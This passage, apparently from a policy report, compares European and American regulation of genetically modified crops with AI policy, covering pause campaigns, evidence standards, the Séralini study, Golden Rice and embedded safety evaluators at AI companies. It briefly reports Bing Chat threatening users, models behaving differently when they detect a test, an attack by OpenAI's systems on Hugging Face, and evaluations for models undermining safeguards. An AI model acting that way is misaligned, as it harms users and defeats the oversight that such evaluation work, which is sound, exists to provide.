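The reasoning changes if any of the assumptions fails. If researchers could learn about harms in a laboratory, regulators could hold the industry back until they had answers. Callander cites work by Joshua Gans showing that speeding up adoption can even make sense when learning comes from use. Gans treats reversible and irreversible adoption separately. Callander adds that politics makes reversal harder over time.

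Callander suggests two ways to win the race. One is to give a dedicated agency authority over AI early, before the industry can influence that decision. The other is to keep the sources of the industry's political power in separate firms. An industry's power depends on how many votes it can deliver, where those votes are, how much money it has and how sympathetic the public finds it. If the firms with the most money are separate from those with the most jobs and the most popular products, the industry will find it harder to control policy.

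American politics in 2026 gives some reason to doubt the third assumption. The AI industry grew enormously and spent heavily on elections, yet the bills before Congress became stricter. In Callander's terms, the industry had money but little public sympathy. Its growth also created opponents, especially near data centers. The industry was already divided, so part of Callander's second remedy was in place without government action. One election year is too little evidence to reject the assumption, though, because companies may become more united or more popular later.

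The crop dispute fits the model better. By the time Americans began to argue seriously about modified food, farmers had planted modified crops across much of the country, and a ban would have hurt them directly. European governments acted before their farmers depended on the seeds.

But Europe also shows the risk of acting early. Lawmakers defined the regulated crops in 1990, six years before the first large shipments arrived, and their definition later covered edited plants they could not have foreseen. Callander's agency could have the same problem. He likes that opponents would need a large majority to weaken it, but its supporters would also need one to correct a mistake in the law that created it.

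A review date helps only if the rule expires unless legislators renew it. The gene-editing regulation requires evaluations but stays in force unless the EU passes another law. A law that expires after five years would force legislators to decide again, but it would also let a small group end a useful rule by blocking its renewal. The better choice depends on which mistake would be harder to fix, keeping a safety rule too long or losing it too soon.

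### Lessons from crop protests for an AI pause

Some people who want to pause AI development have looked to Europe's campaigns against genetically modified crops for guidance. The most detailed attempt is *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 essay by charlieh943 on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether protests could bring about an American pause within about five years. The author, who disclosed having taken part in AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of modified crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only ten more hours on research about social movements.

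The essay gives several reasons for hope. Polls showed public worry about AI, and small groups protesting modified crops had won wide publicity. European opposition to these crops had also risen quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. The essay attributes this rise to "trigger events," shocking incidents that draw attention to a problem, such as mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, though neither was directly connected to modified crops.

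The main obstacle was a lack of political allies. Green parties in European governments had supported the crop campaigners, but few American politicians in 2023 treated AI as a threat to human survival. The essay concludes that a pause would be hard to achieve soon.

Parts of this analysis are now out of date. Amram's count of 162 members of the next Congress who have taken catastrophic risk seriously suggests that allies are now easier to find, although most of them have not endorsed a pause. The essay also described the AI lobby as probably no stronger than the biotech lobby had been, citing more than $140 million in American biotech lobbying from 1998 to 2003. In April 2026, one group, Leading the Future, said that it and its affiliates had raised about that much. Campaign funds differ from lobbying budgets, and the older figure would be larger in today's money, but the AI industry is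 clearly no longer a minor political spender.

Some of the essay's evidence also has other explanations. It reports that European field trials of modified crops fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, and partly credits activists who destroyed crops. But approvals had also stopped over the same period, so companies had less reason to run trials even where nobody attacked them. The essay still advises against sabotaging the supply of AI chips, because violence could drive away supporters and would probably not change the companies' plans.

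The essay's advice on allies looks better. It recommends working with artists, who object to companies training models on their work. In replies to readers, its author noted that many AI researchers were also protesting. Crop campaigners had no comparable support inside Monsanto. Employees have since pressured AI companies, as OpenAI's staff did over Greg Brockman's political donations.

The two cases differ most in what happens when governments do nothing. European companies needed permission to sell a modified crop, so campaigners could keep it off the market by persuading a few governments to delay. American AI companies generally need no permission to train or release a model, so a movement strong enough only to block decisions could not stop them. It would first have to win a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act.

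Even a successful pause could be short. If a president ordered one without a new statute, the next president could cancel it, as Trump canceled Biden's AI order. An American pause also would not protect Americans from a dangerous system built in another country, whereas a European ban kept genetically modified crops out of European fields whatever American farmers planted. If rivals kept developing AI, pressure to end the pause would grow with each advance they made.

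## What polarization costs evidence-based rulemaking

Evidence-based rulemaking means setting and revising rules according to the best available evidence on harms, benefits and the effects of rules. A hypothetical example shows what is lost without it. Suppose a new product has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 100 and otherwise yields a gain of 10. Approving it is worth 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 10 = −1 on average, so a regulator with no other information should ban it and get 0. If a perfect test costs 1, a regulator who runs it and approves the product only if it is safe gets 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average.

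| Policy (invented numbers) | Average value |
|---|---|
| Approve without testing | −1 |
| Ban without testing | 0 |
| Test, then follow the result | 8 |
| Test, then approve whatever the result | −2 |
| Test, then ban whatever the result | −1 |

The test is worthless if someone has already made the decision, but it can be worth running to people who disagree sharply about the danger. An accelerationist who puts the chance of harm at 2 percent values immediate approval at 7.8 and testing at 8.8. A risk-focused person who puts it at 50 percent values a ban at 0 and testing at 4. Anyone whose estimate is between 1 and 90 percent should want the test.

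Distrust can make it reasonable for both the accelerationist and the risk-focused person to refuse testing. If the accelerationist expects the regulator to approve the product only half the time after a clean result, testing is worth 0.98 × 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 3.9, and immediate approval looks better. If the risk-focused person expects the company to sell a harmful product half the time even after it fails the test, testing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × (−100) − 1 = −21, and a ban looks much better.

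Real tests are imperfect and take time, and in this example a test that cost more than 9 would be worse than a ban. So refusing to test is sometimes right for reasons unrelated to polarization.

### Research that never happens

Opponents of modified crops had asked how the plants would affect European weeds, insects and soils. Field trials were the main way to find out, but they had become much rarer by 2002, after activists' attacks and the halt in approvals.

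Britain used its delay better. It agreed with producers to postpone commercial planting, which gave researchers time for the Farm Scale Evaluations. Farmers sowed half of each field with a herbicide-tolerant crop and half with a conventional one, using about 60 fields for each crop. In October 2003 the researchers reported fewer weeds and weed seeds among modified beet and spring oilseed rape, which meant less food for farmland wildlife. Modified maize had more weeds than conventional maize, but partly because farmers had treated the conventional plants with atrazine, a weedkiller the EU was about to withdraw.

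The British government then accepted the maize in principle and opposed the other two crops. This decision matched the findings but did not fully satisfy either camp. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks because of the conditions attached, so farmers planted none of the three crops even though the research had changed official policy.

Critics of the American system argue that permissive rules also left questions unstudied. The FDA's safety consultations on modified foods were voluntary, and companies supplied most of the data. In 2002 a National Research Council panel recommended that the government monitor approved crops for environmental effects. In 2009 about two dozen specialists in corn insects complained to the EPA that seed companies' licenses, which prohibited research without permission, prevented independent work on important questions. They withheld their names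 because they feared the companies would cut them off. The companies later agreed to give university scientists more freedom.

Commercial secrecy explains those licenses better than polarization does, and AI companies have similar reasons to control research. Testing a model's safeguards often means trying to break them, which can violate the developer's terms of service and expose a researcher to a ban or a lawsuit. In 2024, about 350 AI researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for this work.

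Companies may also avoid creating evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns businesses against writing about dangers in documents that an opponent could use in court. It also cites Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. A law that makes companies pay for harm without making them keep records could therefore leave regulators knowing less.

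### The Séralini affair

Researchers had studied genetically modified food extensively by 2012. A European Commission review in 2010 covered 130 projects by more than 500 research groups over 25 years, and concluded that modified organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were more dangerous to eat than other crops. They also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major farming problem, and that modified crops had not visibly sped up the growth of American yields. Some 300 scientists signed a statement in 2015 denying that there was any consensus on safety. They had a point about future products, since a good record for today's crops cannot show that a different modification will be safe.

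In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published a study that seemed to contradict the reassuring research. For two years they had fed rats a herbicide-tolerant Monsanto maize, the herbicide Roundup, or both. They reported more tumors and earlier deaths in the treated rats. In one comparison, 70 percent of treated females died early, against 20 percent of untreated ones. Their photographs of rats with huge tumors spread worldwide.

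Those percentages represented seven rats and two rats. Séralini's team had divided 200 rats into groups of ten, with nine treated groups and one untreated group for each sex. The strain also develops many tumors in old age without treatment. If, for illustration, the maize is harmless and 70 percent of such rats get tumors anyway, the chance that at least nine rats in a particular group of ten get them is about 15 percent. The chance that this happens in at least one of nine treated groups is about 77 percent.

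The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found the study too weak to support its conclusions, but people had already begun to judge it by which side it helped. Reporters who wanted an early copy had to promise not to consult other scientists before publication, so the first news stories contained little criticism. France's prime minister said he would seek a European ban if the results were confirmed. Kenya's government cited the study when it banned imports of genetically modified food that November.

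The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. The journal's editor reported no sign of fraud but called the results inconclusive, an unusual ground for retraction, since journals publish many inconclusive studies. Séralini's supporters blamed Monsanto, and another journal republished the paper in 2014. Documents from lawsuits later showed that Monsanto employees had encouraged scientists to write to the journal, and that the editor had signed a consulting agreement with the company in 2012. The editor said Monsanto had played no part in his decision.

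The critics were right about the study, and its defenders were right that the company had tried to influence what happened to the paper. Someone who heard only one of these facts could easily misjudge the maize or the journal. The EU eventually paid for a much larger two-year study of the same maize, with 50 rats of each sex in the groups tested for cancer. That study found no harmful effects.

### Standards of proof, and rules that outlast their reasons

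EFSA's favorable opinions did not persuade many governments. In February 2014, ministers considered 1507, an insect-resistant maize whose developers had applied in 2001 for permission to grow it. EFSA had repeatedly found the maize unlikely to harm health or the environment, but 19 of the 28 governments opposed it and only five supported it. *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) describes the general pattern as regulatory gridlock.

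A government can vote against a scientific agency's advice without misusing evidence. EFSA advises on safety, and a government may object for other reasons, such as protecting organic farmers. But when governments present those reasons as doubts about safety, researchers can answer the doubts without changing any votes. The 2015 law on national bans reduced this problem by letting governments state their other reasons openly. American officials have also acted on thin evidence when the public was alarmed, as they did in banning Alar.

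A rule adopted during a scare may stay in force after researchers have answered the question behind it. In 2013 the EU required 90-day rat feeding studies for most new modified crops, although EFSA had advised requiring them only when other evidence raised a concern. The Commission was due to review the requirement by mid-2016, and EU-funded researchers concluded that routine feeding studies added little, but the EU kept the requirement. Kenya's ban lasted until October 2022, almost nine years after a journal retracted the study that had prompted it.

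### What delay cost: the case of Golden Rice

The best-known estimate of the harm from delay concerns Golden Rice, which its inventors announced in 2000. They engineered it to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Children who lack vitamin A can go blind or die. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over a decade because of the delay.

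Wesseler and Zilberman reached this figure with a real options model, which accounts for the value of waiting. If a government cannot reverse an approval and expects to learn more soon, it may reasonably wait even when the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. They calculated that the costs of approval must have seemed to be at least $199 million a year for India's delay to be rational. They treated that sum as a measure of the opposition's power.

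The estimate assumes that the rice was available from early in the decade. The original version contained little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. Indian breeders later crossed a form of the improved rice with a popular local variety and got stunted, low-yielding plants, because the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone has argued that such breeding problems, rather than activists, kept the rice from farmers.

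Supporters answer that regulation caused some of the breeding problems. Regulators approve one DNA insertion at a time, and each approval is expensive, so developers had to commit early to an insertion that might turn out badly. This is plausible, but it means the opposition and the technical difficulties are hard to separate.

The figure depends heavily on the start date. It averages 140,000 life-years a year, so each year in which the rice was not yet ready removes at least a tenth of the total. It also depends on whether farmers would have planted the rice, whether families would have eaten it, and how far vitamin capsules would have helped the same children. The true loss from unnecessary delay could be well below 1.4 million life-years and still be very large.

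The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021. In April 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit, citing conflicting scientific views about the rice's safety, although food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had found no safety problem. If any scientific disagreement is enough to stop a product, its opponents can block it just by keeping the disagreement going.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

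Both camps in AI policy appeal to evidence, but they disagree about what to do when it is insufficient. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz argued that lawmakers should keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of earlier computer systems. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

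Casper and colleagues argue that a demand for proof can become a way to delay regulation. AI companies hold much of the evidence, and outsiders cannot prove a harm without it. Legislators then cite the lack of proof as a reason to reject disclosure laws that would have produced it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used the same tactic for decades. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, concluded that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay."

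The available evidence can also mislead because some dangers are easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly check whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group, but measuring what years of use do to a society is much harder. A good safety record may also fail to reveal the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

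Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with an AI system, as a ban on a food ingredient limits what a manufacturer may sell. Process rules govern how developers work and what they must record, and are more like nutrition labeling requirements. They argue that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules at once. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them in February 2025 and the United States had adopted one.

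Bommasani's group made its own case in 2025 but recommended many of the same measures. They agreed that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms afterward and protect independent researchers. They also distinguished harms AI already causes, such as fraud and fake sexual images, from dangers with only partial evidence, such as biological attacks and loss of control.

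The two groups still differ over details that affect laws like SB 53. Bommasani's group warned against using computing power alone to decide which developers a law covers, because it is a poor measure of danger. Casper and colleagues accept that it is a poor measure but think this hardly matters for process rules, since the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork.

Even rules meant to produce evidence can have drawbacks. Europe's compulsory rat studies continued after researchers had found them uninformative, and small developers may find reporting duties harder to meet than large ones do. A related worry is that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that a democracy should be free to act on what it learns. This is persuasive, but it will not reassure a company that expects its opponents to exploit every report.

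The argument resembles a polarized dispute in some ways. Casper and colleagues criticize the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had business ties. Readers needed to know this, and the 2025 version listed such ties. But the merits of the recommendations do not depend on them.

A demand for precaution, like a demand for proof, can be a way to avoid evidence. Someone who wants to halt AI can dismiss every reassuring test on the ground that a dangerous model might hide its abilities. The worry is reasonable, because models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI on this problem. But if no test result could lift a restriction, testing has no influence on it.

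One way to limit both demands is to agree in advance which result will lead to which action. For example, a regulator could announce that it will allow a model's release if the model fails to complete a set of cyberattacks under specified conditions, and require stronger safeguards if it succeeds. People who disagree about the danger can still accept the procedure because each expects to be proved right, but they must then trust whoever decides what the test showed.

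### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic's chief executive promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company to check its safety work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outsiders "employee-like access." NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) connects Altman's promise to an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies had signed a White House accord that called for outside auditors or evaluators.

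On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access to internal AI tools for staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees have this access and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

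A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. It states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

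| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, data and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Confidential information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Confidential information and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
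| What evaluators can reveal about the limits | Whether redactions affected their conclusions | How redactions and missing confirmations affected their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and the effect |

Evaluators' conversations with staff are a particular problem. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive with an employee who is not on an approved list. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships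 with evaluators.

Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. Both judgments seem right. The program's value will depend on whether the second round, which Transluce expects in early 2027, gives evaluators more access.

METR's work at Anthropic offers the first evidence of what such arrangements produce. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's preset early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly crossed. In May, METR (2026) had also said it expected Anthropic to update an earlier risk report as its reviewers anticipated.

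The public could check much less of METR's second November report, which assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could publish its conclusions and describe what was missing. It also warned that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, which makes its absence more serious.

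A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version of METR's report. In a letter of December 4, White (2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*) refused on Anthropic's behalf because the redacted details could help other developers move faster. White summarized METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

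Anthropic's competitive reason for secrecy is also a safety argument, since faster rivals could make AI more dangerous. Byrne's proposal would address much of that concern, because a committee can read a document without publishing it. As long as only METR and Anthropic have seen the evidence, each camp can interpret the gaps as it likes.

Another weakness is that evaluators can be paid by the companies they evaluate. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Transluce, by contrast, accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI provides computing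 power and had to approve the staff.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays auditors can matter a lot. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues helped the regulator assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the central funding alone contributed.

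Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring an AI system's intentions. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of AI evaluation and the evaluators' independence. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that access is of limited use without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

### Disclosure, incident reports, joint reviews and expiry dates

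Laws such as SB 53 do not depend on a company's willingness to invite evaluators in. Disclosure is popular, but it is uncertain whether it improves behavior. A well-known study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades. In 2019 Daniel Ho and two colleagues reanalyzed the data and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. They traced the apparent drop to an earlier salmonella outbreak that had inflated the starting figures. Restaurant grades are also far easier to understand than an AI company's safety framework, so published frameworks may mostly help specialists and regulators.

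Incident reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. Drug regulators have used them for decades to find rare side effects, but doctors and patients report only a small share of cases. A 2006 review of 37 studies found that the median share of cases left unreported was 94 percent. Such reports are therefore a poor measure of how common a problem is. A rise in reported AI incidents could mean that models have become more dangerous or that companies are reporting incidents more honestly. California's first required public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, so nobody can yet judge how well its system works.

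Joint scientific reports could help where the camps disagree about causes and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left at least one premise unstated in 76 percent of the arguments they examined, most often a value or a definition. Writing a report together would force people from both camps to state more of these premises. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, had 96 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies. The contributors did not have to agree on how likely the worst outcomes were.

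Earlier joint reports have a mixed record. The United Nations' climate panel published its first assessment in 1990 and gave governments a common account of the science, yet American voters later divided by party over whether warming had begun. A joint report also loses much of its value when one side leaves before the end. Monsanto and Syngenta withdrew from a large international assessment of agriculture, finished in 2008, because they objected to its treatment of biotechnology. The United States, Canada and Australia did not fully endorse the result.

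Expiry dates are supposed to make governments look at new findings. EU approvals of genetically modified crops last ten years, and in 2007 Monsanto applied to renew permission to grow MON 810, an insect-resistant maize. The European Food Safety Authority gave a favorable opinion in 2009, but more than a decade later officials had still not decided. EU law lets a crop stay on the market while officials consider its renewal, so farmers in Spain kept planting MON 810 under its 1998 approval.
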